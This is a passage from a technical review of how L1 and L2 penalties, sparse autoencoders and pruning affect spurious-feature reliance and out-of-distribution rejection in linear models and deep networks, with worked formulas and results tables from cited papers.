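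Validation accuracy would have been a fairly good guide to penalty strength here. In Texas, the model with the best validation accuracy would score 0.57 points below the best choice, while the model with the weakest penalty would score 9.5 points below it.

### Ridge can increase reliance on the background

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves that an L2 penalty can make a linear model rely more on a spurious feature. In the paper's data, the label depends only on core features, such as a boat, but these are correlated with spurious features, such as blue water. Bombari and Mondelli measure the model's reliance on the water by replacing the boat with an unrelated object, keeping the water, and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label.

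A version with one core feature and one spurious feature shows how this happens. Both have variance one, their correlation is $\alpha$, and the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data, the ridge weights are

$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1 + \lambda - \alpha^2}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \alpha^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{\alpha\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \alpha^2}$$

and the covariance is $\alpha\, w_{\text{spurious}}$. For $\alpha = 0.9$ this gives the following values.

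| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight ÷ core weight | Covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

Without a penalty, the model doesn't use the background. The ridge penalty is smaller when the weight is split between two correlated features, so the spurious weight at first rises as the penalty gets stronger. The covariance eventually falls because all the outputs shrink, but the spurious weight keeps growing relative to the core weight. A classifier's decisions depend on the relative weights, so a very strong penalty doesn't stop it from relying on the background.

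Ridge had no such effect in Cheng and colleagues' Gaussian model, where it rescaled all the weights equally. In that model, each feature gives independent evidence about the label, and all the features are equally noisy. Here, the background gives no information about the label beyond what the core feature already provides.

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that choosing λ by ID accuracy does not reliably avoid the problem. When there is enough data and the core features are uncorrelated with equal variances, the λ with the lowest ID test loss lies in the range where the covariance is positive and rising. The background helps predict new ID examples when the penalty and limited data prevent the model from using the core features perfectly.

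Over-parameterisation can have the same effect without an explicit penalty. One example is a model that passes the input through a very large number of fixed random features and trains only the final weights. It behaves like linear regression with a positive ridge penalty, even when its own λ is zero. In experiments, a two-layer network with little or no regularisation also learned spurious correlations between digits and colours, and between boats or trucks and their backgrounds.

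An L1 penalty would avoid the background in the two-feature example, where the lasso weights are $1-\lambda$ on the core feature and 0 on the background for every $\lambda$ below 1. But this depends on a single core feature being enough to determine the label. Suppose instead that the label is the scaled sum of four independent core features, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and that the background is a noisy copy of the label with a correlation of 0.9. For any $\lambda$ between 0.17 and 0.9, the lasso then uses only the background, because one weight on the background replaces four on the core features. A sparsity penalty can therefore favour the background when a class is defined by several features and a single background feature summarises them.

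### Opposite trends in ID and OOD accuracy

Improving in-distribution (ID) accuracy can reduce accuracy on shifted data, even when only a linear layer changes. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, using Camelyon17. This dataset is for detecting tumours in tissue slides, and its shifted images come from a different hospital. They froze the features of ten networks trained from different random starting weights, then retrained each final layer for one to ten epochs. They also trained sets of 24 linear classifiers together, with a penalty that encouraged each to respond to different features.

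Among classifiers built on the same frozen features, OOD accuracy often rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell. The trend was faint with ordinary training, which produced a narrow range of ID accuracies, and much clearer with the diverse classifiers. When Teney and colleagues combined the results from all ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, the trend disappeared. They argue that earlier studies missed it by comparing too narrow a range of models.

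They found similar patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. They explain these patterns with a linear model in which each spurious feature equals the label plus noise, and the noise changes between environments. If the noise changes enough, adding a spurious feature reduces the ID loss and increases the OOD loss.

The Census results show a weaker form of this trade-off. Between 102 and 449 features, validation accuracy rose by 0.19 points and Texas accuracy fell by 0.57. Most of the later fall in Texas accuracy happened while validation accuracy was nearly constant, so ID data gave almost no information about it. Teney and colleagues didn't test an L1 penalty, and they say it is difficult to estimate how common such trade-offs are.

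### Retraining a network's last layer with an L1 penalty

A network that relies on the background may still have learned good features of the object. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%, but its worst-class accuracy was 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They also found that the logits for an image were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, which supports using an additive model for these networks.

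Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the features and replaces only the final layer. They fit a new logistic regression to a dataset in which every combination of class and background is equally common. This dataset is small compared with the number of features, so they use an L1 penalty to drop the irrelevant ones. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst group. The last two datasets contain text. One has pairs of sentences, with negation as the spurious cue, and the other has online comments, with mentions of identity groups as the cue.

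| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 |

Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. The comparison doesn't show how much the L1 penalty contributed, because the retrained layer was also trained on balanced data, which discourages reliance on the background as reweighting does.

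The same experiments offer some support for the concern about L2 penalties. When Kirichenko and colleagues increased weight decay tenfold when training the original Waterbirds network, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 24.1% with data augmentation and from 73.4% to 66.4% without it. Worst-group accuracy also fell on CelebA, but by less than the variation between runs.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined which features this method removes by repeating it on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. In the photographs, nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin, and no malignant case did. Retraining set 65% of the final-layer weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin images. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on malignant lesions without a patch, but fell from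 94% to 78% on benign lesions without one.

Maps of where individual units were active suggested why some reliance on the patch remained. Some units responded mainly to the patch, and retraining gave them zero weight. Others responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present, and some of these units kept their weights. A penalty on the final layer can only keep or drop such a unit as a whole. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate.

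After retraining, the classifier was more accurate on lesions with patches than on those without, at 96% against 78% for benign lesions and 99% against 86% for malignant ones. The researchers had to paste patches onto the malignant images because no real examples existed, so the classifier may have done better on lesions with patches because it learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

With little extra work, researchers could test rejection in these classifiers by fitting the last layer at several penalty strengths and comparing the maximum logits for birds and empty scenes. Distance scores computed from the frozen features would be the same at every strength, because the penalty changes only the last layer.

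### The case for many spurious features

A model with many different spurious features can generalise better than one with a few, because the errors those features cause may cancel out. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the example of a dog with brown fur standing on grass. One model associates grass with cows and gives cow the highest score. Another associates brown fur with camels and gives camel the highest score. Both give dog a lower score, but averaging their outputs gives dog the highest score.

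Their theory has three classes. Invariant features always point to the correct class. Each spurious feature does so in training, but in the new data it points to a random class with probability $p$. A model with two invariant and three spurious features makes a mistake if enough of the spurious ones point to the same wrong class. Averaging it with a model that uses two other invariant and three other spurious features gives an error of

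$$\frac{2p^5}{81} + \frac{17p^6}{729}$$

or 2.7% at $p = 0.9$. The published error for one model is $p^3/9$, or 8.1%, but counting ties in the same way as for the pair gives $5p^3/27$, or 13.5%. The pair is more accurate in either case.

Lin and colleagues tested this on images of digits with 32 coloured patches, each a separate spurious feature. At $p = 0.7$, two networks had accuracies of 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 78.6%. With only one spurious feature, averaging helped little because both networks learned the same one.

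However, averaging the two models in the theory also doubles the number of invariant features. Their general formula for a single model allows the number of spurious features to change alone. With $n_v$ invariant and $n_s$ spurious features, OOD accuracy increases with

$$\frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

This quantity falls as $n_s$ grows, reaches its minimum at $n_s = n_v/(1-p)$, and then rises. Adding spurious features eventually helps because each one still points to the correct class more often than to any other, and their errors are independent. Whether errors were correlated also mattered in the Gaussian model of rejection, where any L1 penalty made rejection worse when the shared features of OOD inputs leaned in random directions.

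The formula also shows how partial feature selection could reduce OOD accuracy. With five invariant features and $p = 0.9$, cutting the number of spurious features from 500 to 50 would make the model less accurate. The model would have to lose another 45 spurious features to regain its original accuracy.

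## What a sparsity penalty does inside a deep network

An L1 penalty on a deep network's weights can set most of them to zero without removing any features. In the linear models, each feature had one weight, so a zero weight removed the feature from the decision. A deep network computes each feature from many weights, and training can often rearrange those weights to reduce the penalty without changing the output. For the same reason, weight decay, which is an L2 penalty, can behave like an L1 penalty on whole features.

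### Weights and features

A unit in the last block of a ResNet-18 combines 512 channels over a 3 × 3 patch, so it has 4,608 incoming weights. If a penalty set 90% of them to zero, the remaining 460 or so might still compute nearly the same feature. To remove the feature, the penalty would have to set all the incoming weights or all the outgoing weights to zero.

The features also change during training. The lasso in the Gaussian model selected from a fixed list of features, whereas a network can learn new ones that incur a smaller penalty. For example, one unit that responds to either a beak or water could replace a separate unit for each. The network would then have fewer features but depend on the background as much as before.

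Normalisation layers weaken the penalty further. Many networks standardise each unit's output $z = w^\top x$ over a batch of training images:

$$N(z) = \frac{z - \text{mean}(z)}{\text{sd}(z)}$$

Multiplying $w$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies $z$, its mean and its standard deviation by $c$, so $N(z)$ stays the same. The L1 penalty $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$, however, also scales by $c$. Training can therefore make the penalty almost vanish by shrinking all the weights together, without dropping any feature. In practice, training takes steps of finite size and never reaches this limit, and the penalty can still push the smallest weights to zero along the way. But $\lambda$ does not set a fixed penalty for using a feature, as it would in a linear model.

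### When an L2 penalty becomes an L1 penalty

Suppose a signal passes through two weights in turn, $u$ and $v$, so that its effective weight is $w = uv$. Many pairs give the same $w$, and a penalty favours the cheapest pair. For an L2 penalty,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + v^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|u| - |v|\big)^2 + |uv| \;\ge\; |w|$$

For a fixed product $w = uv$, the minimum of $\frac{1}{2}(u^2 + v^2)$ is $|w|$, reached when $|u| = |v| = \sqrt{|w|}$. The smallest L2 penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(u^2 + v^2)$ on the two weights is therefore $\lambda|w|$, the same as an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ on their product.

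An L1 penalty on the two weights has a different minimum:

$$|u| + |v| = \big(\sqrt{|u|} - \sqrt{|v|}\big)^2 + 2\sqrt{|uv|} \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{|w|}$$

The square root rises steeply near zero, so small weights incur a large penalty relative to their size. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - 0.3)^2$ used earlier, the best effective weights are as follows.

| Penalty strength λ | w under L2 on u and v | w under L1 on u and v |
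| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

As λ increases under the L1 penalty, the best weight falls to 0.2 and then jumps to zero at a λ of about 0.045. Zero is also a local minimum at every positive λ. Near $u = v = 0$, the loss changes in proportion to $uv$, which is much smaller than the penalty's $|u| + |v|$, so weights that start close enough to zero stay there even if the feature is useful.

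The L2 penalty adds no such trap. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) prove that every local minimum of the L2-penalised product corresponds to a local minimum of the L1 problem, and vice versa, even for the complicated losses of neural networks. They also allow different penalties $\alpha u^2$ and $\beta v^2$ on the two weights, whose smallest total for a given product $w = uv$ is $2\sqrt{\alpha\beta}\,|w|$. They state that $|u| = |v|$ at the minimum in this case too, which is true only if $\alpha = \beta$, but the equivalence with L1 doesn't depend on that claim.

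Longer chains penalise small weights even more sharply. If $w$ is a product of $D$ weights, an L2 penalty on those weights is at least $\tfrac{\lambda D}{2}|w|^{2/D}$. For three weights, this bound is proportional to $|w|^{2/3}$.

Whether an L2 penalty affects rejection depends on how the weights are connected. In the Gaussian model, an L2 penalty on a plain linear classifier had no effect on AUROC. If each feature had its own pair of weights, $w_j = u_j v_j$, the same penalty would become the lasso, which raised AUROC from 0.613 to 0.728 at the best penalty strength.

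If the network instead has a layer of linear units that each connect to every input, the smallest penalty for producing the weights $w$ is λ times the length of $w$, achieved by using a single unit. This penalty doesn't depend on how $w$ divides its length among the features, so the weights stay proportional to $\mu$ and AUROC stays at 0.613. Two networks can therefore represent the same linear classifiers and use the same penalty, even though only one of them selects features.

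### Weight decay in a two-layer ReLU network

The same algebra applies to whole units when the network is nonlinear. A two-layer ReLU network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\ u_j^\top x)$$

where $u_j$ is the list of weights into unit $j$ and $v_j$ is the weight out of it. Multiplying $u_j$ by a positive number multiplies the unit's output by the same number, so we can rewrite the network with incoming weights of length one:

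$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\ \hat u_j^\top x), \qquad \hat u_j = \frac{u_j}{\lVert u_j \rVert}, \qquad a_j = v_j \lVert u_j \rVert$$

Weight decay on both layers then satisfies

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j \big(\lVert u_j \rVert^2 + v_j^2\big) \;\ge\; \lambda \sum_j |a_j|$$

with equality when $\lVert u_j \rVert = |v_j|$ for every unit. At its minimum, weight decay is therefore a lasso on features that the network has learned itself, with $a_j$ as the weight of feature $j$. A network trained with ordinary weight decay may already be under pressure to use few units. Ziyin and Wang prove the corresponding equivalence for a single number multiplying a list of weights.

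With one input, each unit adds a bend to the graph of $f$, and $|a_j|$ is the change of slope at that bend. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) cites a result that, for infinitely wide networks of this kind, very weak weight decay favours the function with the smallest $\int |f''(x)|\,dx$, the total change of slope.

In a classifier with several classes, $v_j$ contains one weight per class, and the penalty on the unit is λ times the product of the lengths of $u_j$ and $v_j$. This encourages sparsity across units but not among a unit's connections to the classes. If each unit's incoming weights have length one, a unit with an outgoing weight of 1 to each of four classes has a penalty of $2\lambda$, while four units that each have an outgoing weight of 1 to a single class have a total penalty of $4\lambda$. Weight decay may therefore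 favour features that serve several classes. Such features might also respond to unfamiliar objects, in which case having fewer units wouldn't help rejection.

Normalisation can remove this sparsity pressure. If the network standardises $u_j^\top x$ before applying $v_j$, the length of $u_j$ has no effect on the output and can shrink towards zero. This leaves only $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}v_j^2$, an ordinary L2 penalty. Many normalisation layers multiply each standardised output by a trainable number $\gamma_j$. If the training code applies weight decay to $\gamma_j$ too, the penalty becomes $\lambda|v_j\gamma_j|$ and the L1 behaviour returns, so weight decay can again select units.

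Implicit sparsity would fit with the reliance on a few dominant parameters that Xu and Yang found in ordinarily trained classifiers.

### Sparsity from small initial weights

Training can favour sparse solutions even without a penalty. Woodworth and colleagues studied a linear model whose effective weights are differences of squares, $w_i = p_i^2 - r_i^2$. They started every $p_i$ and $r_i$ at the same value α and trained by gradient descent in very small steps. With fewer training examples than features, many choices of $w$ fit the data exactly. They proved that if training reaches an exact fit, it is the one that minimises

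$$\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z\,\text{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{z}{2}\right)$$

For large α this is close to a sum of squares, and for α near zero it is close to a sum of absolute values. The starting weights therefore determine whether training favours an L2 or an L1 solution.

The approach to L1 is very slow, as we can see by comparing the penalty on one weight with the penalty when that weight is split evenly over two features. Under L2, two weights of 0.5 receive half the penalty of one weight of 1, while under L1 the penalties are equal. The table gives the same ratio, calculated from the formula.

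| Starting value α | Cost of two weights of 0.5 ÷ cost of one weight of 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 0.000001 | 0.97 |

Woodworth and colleagues' bound for getting close to the L1 solution requires the initialisation scale α to be exponentially small. They note that training from such small values may take too long to be practical. Adding layers speeds up the transition to the L1 solution as α shrinks, and they found similar behaviour in deep ReLU networks.

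Sparsity can improve accuracy on new data from the training distribution. When only $r$ of $d$ features matter, the L1 solution needs a number of examples proportional to $r \log d$, while the L2 solution needs a number proportional to $d$. But if weak features are the ones that identify OOD inputs, as in the reversed Gaussian model, L1's tendency to discard them could make rejection worse.

### Applying an L1 penalty to a real network

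Adding an L1 penalty to the loss and running gradient descent usually doesn't produce weights that are exactly zero, so a classifier trained this way is not necessarily sparse. The penalty moves each weight towards zero by a fixed amount at every step, so a small weight overshoots zero and then moves back. Ziyin and Wang tested plain gradient descent on a lasso problem with a known solution, and it failed to reach a sparse solution at every learning rate they tried.

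Their method, spred, uses the product result by replacing each weight with a product of two weights, applying weight decay to both and training as usual. On the lasso problem, it matched the known solution at every penalty strength.

They then applied it to all 11 million or so weights of a ResNet-18. Trained on CIFAR-10, the network reached 93% accuracy with or without the method, but the method made its weights much sparser. Accuracy stayed above 90% with only about 22,000 weights left, or one in 500. A network can thus lose nearly all its weights with little loss of accuracy on ID images. These experiments measured accuracy and compression, so they don't show whether the remaining weights compute fewer features or what happens to OOD rejection.

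A version of the method selects features directly. It multiplies each input by a trainable number and applies weight decay to that multiplier and to all the first-layer weights that use the input. This penalises those weights as a group, so a multiplier of zero removes the input from the network. Ziyin and Wang tested this version on six gene-expression datasets with about 300 examples and 40,000 inputs each. On all six, it predicted the labels better than a network with a plain L1 penalty. Applying the same kind of multiplier to a classifier's penultimate features would be much closer to the linear lasso than applying an L1 penalty to every weight.

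### Direct tests of weight penalties

A brief literature search found no experiment that trains a deep classifier at several L1 strengths and measures OOD rejection at each. Anyone running such an experiment would need to check how many weights and units reached zero, and to vary weight decay separately, since weight decay may already promote sparsity.

*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) comes closest, comparing AUROC for a DenseNet, another common image network, trained with and without weight decay. With only those two settings, the comparison can't show a peak at an intermediate strength like the one in the Gaussian model, or separate the effect of sparsity from the other effects of weight decay.

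Weight decay can change which rule a network learns. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained small transformers on a task where several rules fit the ID data equally well. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer models learned a rule about the first symbol, which was right on only about 55% of shifted inputs. With weight decay, every one-layer model learned a rule about equal counts. The paper suggests that weight decay pruned features that the ID task didn't need.

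This is evidence about OOD generalisation, not rejection, because the shifted inputs still had correct labels.

### Penalties on activations

A penalty can also act on the activations $h_j(x)$ instead of the weights:

$$L(w) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j |h_j(x)|\Big]$$

where the average is over training inputs. This encourages the network to use few features on each image but still allows a large and varied set overall, which Dietterich and Guyer's account of rejection would favour.

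This penalty has a loophole similar to the one that normalisation creates. Halving all the activations and doubling the weights that read them leaves the logits unchanged but halves the penalty. A limit or penalty on the next layer's weights prevents this. ID training does not directly constrain OOD activations, and if they become as sparse as the ID activations, the score may not improve.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Energy-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Sparsity Regularization*, trained networks to represent ID inputs sparsely, aiming to make the outputs for ID and OOD inputs differ more. They wanted to improve the energy score without the large outlier dataset and dataset-specific settings that earlier energy-based training needed. Their training objective has no parameters to tune, which avoids having to choose λ without OOD data. But there is also no penalty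 strength to vary, so the method can't be used to find where more sparsity stops helping.

Chen and colleagues also combined the sparsity term with outlier exposure, using an outlier dataset of 40 MB instead of 230 GB, and report that the combined method beat earlier detectors by a large margin. However, outlier exposure trains the network to treat unfamiliar images differently, so that margin doesn't measure the benefit of sparsity alone. Their follow-up, *Exploring feature sparsity for out-of-distribution detection* (2024), offers one training procedure with outlier data and one without, and reports better detection on a range of datasets and networks. The procedure without outliers is the better test of sparsity, because its training data includes no examples of what to reject.

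### Sparse autoencoders on a fixed network

Two papers from 2026 make a classifier's features sparse after training. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the classifier's feature vector $h$ from a longer vector $z$ with at most $k$ non-zero activations, and the detector scores $z$ instead of $h$. Unlike an L1 penalty during training, this doesn't change the classifier's weights, labels or accuracy. The logits don't change either, whereas Sun and Li's *DICE* removes final-layer weights before computing the score.

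Like feature selection, the autoencoder can't recover evidence that the classifier has lost. It can only make existing differences easier to measure.

*Sparsity as a Key* applies this to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Its autoencoder expands 768 features into 7,680 units and keeps 128 active for each image. Since every input keeps the same number of units, the number itself can't identify OOD inputs. The detector instead compares how activation is distributed among the units that are most active for the predicted class. It takes the top 15% of units for that class, scales the input's activations to sum to one, and does the same for the class average. With $P$ for the input and $Q$ for the class, the score is

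$$S(x) = -\sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose a class average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). An ID input with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) scores −0.03, while an OOD input that activates all three units equally scores −0.32. The paper found that OOD inputs tend to have flatter profiles like this. They also activate the units more weakly overall, but the scaling removes that difference.

The table gives results, in per cent, on two near-OOD and three far-OOD datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects the class distance for how unusual the input is compared with the training data as a whole.

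| Score | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD | FPR95, all five | AUROC, all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax probability | 81.9 | 51.7 | 63.7 | 81.0 |
| Energy | 93.2 | 85.3 | 88.5 | 72.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.5 | 31.9 | 47.3 | 84.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66.1 | 30.0 | 44.4 | 87.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65.4 | 28.8 | 43.4 | 87.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65.2 | 24.8 | 41.0 | 87.3 |

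The sparse autoencoder had the lowest FPR95, but nearly all of its advantage over the relative Mahalanobis distance was on far-OOD inputs. The paper also tested a newer version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales the features to length one. Averaging its results over the same five datasets gives an FPR95 of 39.5% and an AUROC of 88.7%, both slightly better than the autoencoder's. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the autoencoder's FPR95 was 45.4% and ViM's was 40.2%.

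The result also depends on the scoring formula. Using Euclidean distance to compare profiles, with the same sparse representation, raised FPR95 from 41.0% to 44.8%, about the same as Mahalanobis distance gives on the original features. Cosine similarity gave 57.5%.

The paper varied the number of active units, $k$, from 32 to 256 and the total number of units from 3,840 to 11,520. FPR95 was lowest at the chosen setting of 128 active units out of 7,680, and AUROC changed little across the range. Larger autoencoders generally needed more active units. The lowest FPR95 is also the paper's main result, so the paper seems to have chosen $k$ using the test datasets, which gives the method a small advantage.

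*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate autoencoder on each of several layers. At each layer, it measures the cosine similarity between the input's sparse activations and the average activations for the predicted class, then averages these similarities over the layers. Earlier layers may keep evidence that later ones lose. For instance, texture photographs were easier to separate from in-distribution images in the earlier layers of the paper's vision transformer.

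On eight datasets of unfamiliar content, their method had an average FPR95 of 26.4% with the vision transformer, compared with 33.9% for the best of seven other scores, but on the two near-OOD datasets it was within one point of the best alternative. With a ResNet-50, the overall advantage disappeared. Its AUROC was 89.6%, compared with 89.3% for ViM, and its FPR95 was slightly worse, at 30.5% compared with 29.3%.

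Using several layers explains part of the improvement. Karmacharya and colleagues found that adding earlier layers also improved a nearest-neighbour score computed on ordinary activations, without an autoencoder. The relative gain was larger for this score than for their own method, which was still more accurate overall.

They also report good detection of shifted images, such as corrupted photographs of the ImageNet classes. Detecting these images is useful for a system that should reject unusual inputs, but it conflicts with the aim of OOD generalisation.

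Strong sparsity made this detector worse. Performance improved as Karmacharya and colleagues allowed more active units, and levelled off only beyond $k = 448$. They suggest that fewer units can't represent all the visual concepts needed to tell the ImageNet classes apart.

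## Pruning a network's weights during training

Pruning modestly improved rejection in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, usually without reducing accuracy. An independent comparison of eight pruning methods found that rejection mostly stayed the same, and at very high sparsity it can get much worse. It is also unclear why pruning sometimes improves rejection. There is little evidence that pruned networks drop shared features, and which weights are removed can matter more than how many.

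### Iterative magnitude pruning

Cheng and colleagues used iterative magnitude pruning, which comes from research on the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. In each round of the CIFAR experiments, they trained the network for 200 passes through the data (epochs), then removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their early values.

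Removing 20% of the remaining weights in each of nine rounds leaves $0.8^9$, or about 13%, of the original weights. Including the training of the final network, this takes ten full training runs instead of one. A ResNet-18 would still have about 1.5 million weights, or 30 for each CIFAR-10 training image, so it would remain over-parameterised in the sense of having more parameters than training examples.

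If we applied this procedure to the Gaussian model, where the 50,000 shared features all have the same weight, each round would remove about a fifth of those remaining at random, and retraining would give the Bayes classifier for the rest. AUROC would rise from 0.613 to 0.667 after eight rounds, close to its peak, and fall back to 0.651 after fifteen. But the ID error would increase from 0.7% to 8.8% after eight rounds and 13.9% after fifteen. Deep networks lost almost no accuracy at similar sparsity, so pruning them can't have the same effect as removing useful features from this linear model.

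### Rejection late in training

Cheng and colleagues found that rejection can get worse while accuracy is still improving. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured its AUROC throughout training, using scene photographs as OOD inputs. At first, test accuracy and AUROC both rose. Once training error was close to zero, test accuracy kept rising but AUROC fell. Late in training, accuracy was steady while AUROC varied sharply from one epoch to the next. They saw the same decline and instability with other OOD datasets and with a WideResNet-28-10, which has many more units per layer.

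They attribute the decline to memorisation. Pruning made the decline smaller, as this account predicts. However, the learning rate also fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, and these experiments don't separate the effect of smaller training steps from that of memorisation.

The late instability makes it risky to judge a network from a single set of final weights. When Cheng and colleagues moved the final weights a small distance in random directions, AUROC changed sharply. Their remedy is to average the weights $\theta_t$ over the later epochs:

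$$\theta^{\text{avg}}_{t+1} = \tau\,\theta^{\text{avg}}_t + (1-\tau)\,\theta_{t+1}, \qquad \tau = \frac{t - t_0}{t - t_0 + 1}$$

With this $\tau$, the method takes a plain average over every epoch after $t_0 = 100$, although they call it an exponential moving average, which would favour recent epochs. The averaged network's AUROC was steadier but still declined late in training. The full method, Average of Pruning, first prunes the network and then averages the weights during the final training run.

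### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and scored by softmax probability. Each figure is a percentage averaged over six OOD datasets of textures, house numbers and scenes.

| Network | Pruned | Weights averaged | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | No | No | 91.63 | 50.00 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | No | 92.94 | 46.19 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | Yes | 93.32 | 45.95 |
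| WideResNet-28-10 | No | No | 91.24 | 46.21 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | No | 93.43 | 41.55 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | Yes | 93.99 | 37.22 |

Pruning alone raises AUROC by 1.3 points on the ResNet-18 and 2.2 points on the WideResNet, which is most of the total gain. Without pruning, the standard deviation of AUROC between runs was 0.3 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.1 on the WideResNet, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On the WideResNet, adding averaging reduces FPR95 further, by almost as much as pruning did.

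The comparison has no row for averaging without pruning, so we can't tell how much the effects of the two overlap. Cheng and colleagues point out that averaging weights approximates an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, and that ensembles are known to improve OOD detection. Averaging alone also takes far less compute, since it needs one training run instead of ten. If it gave most of the benefit, there would be little reason to prune for OOD rejection.

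Gains were larger with some other scores. For the ResNet-18, the full method raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 92.6% to 95.5% and cut its FPR95 from 35% to 26%. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, it raised the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score from 80.4% to 84.4%, and that of ViM from 81.0% to 86.2%. One published result looks like a copying error, because nearest neighbours and ViM have the same FPR95 (25.3%) and standard deviation (1.63) for the pruned ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

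Accuracy hardly changed. It fell from 94.98% to 94.89% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and rose by at most 0.6 points in the other three combinations of network and dataset.

The method added less to outlier exposure, which already gave an AUROC of 98.7%. The full method raised this to 98.9%.

On ImageNet, Cheng and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 to 80% sparsity in a single step. They tested five scores on three OOD datasets, and AUROC improved in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 0.9 points. Ten of the gains were under one point, and the three largest were all for the maximum logit. The ImageNet results don't include standard deviations, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. Gains were bigger on Tiny-ImageNet, a version with 200 classes and smaller images, where the energy score improved by 2.4 to 5.1 points. But its FPR95 was still at least 80%, which is poor for a detector.

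If over-parameterisation causes the problem, wider networks should benefit more from pruning. This was true of the two WideResNets tested on CIFAR-10. The full method raised softmax AUROC by 2.7 points for the WideResNet-28-10 but only 1.0 for the WideResNet-40-2, which is deeper and much narrower. MobileNet doesn't fit this pattern. It was designed to be small, yet gained 1.9 points, slightly more than the ResNet-18.

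### Which weights to remove

Cheng and colleagues pruned up to 15 times, and rejection improved at first and then got worse. Pruned networks did better than the full one over a wide range of sparsity, so it may not be essential to stop at exactly the right round. But choosing the best round poses the same problem as choosing λ for the lasso, because finding the peak requires OOD data.

Removing weights at random reduced AUROC. Removing the smallest weights but continuing to train the remaining weights from their current values, instead of resetting them, also worked less well than the full procedure. Networks with the same number of weights can therefore differ in how well they reject unfamiliar inputs, depending on which weights remain and how they were trained.

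Cheng and colleagues also tested three methods that make a network sparse during a single training run. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 60%, 80% and 90% sparsity, all three had an AUROC 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than the full network's. One of them, GraNet, reached an AUROC of 93.1% at 60% sparsity, slightly more than iterative pruning without averaging. The three methods' accuracy was 0.1 to 1.0 points lower than the full network's, but they don't require repeated training.

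In *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks*, Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues (2022) give a more extreme example of how much the choice of weights matters. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, froze its weights, and searched for a subnetwork containing half of them three times, each with a different goal. The table compares rejection of house numbers with accuracy on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, blur and similar changes.

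| Network | AUROC, house numbers | Accuracy, corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the weights | 90.3% | 66.2% |
| Half, chosen to reject OOD images | 99.7% | 64.5% |
| Half, chosen to classify noisy images | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| Half, chosen to resist adversarial changes | 77.6% | 68.8% |

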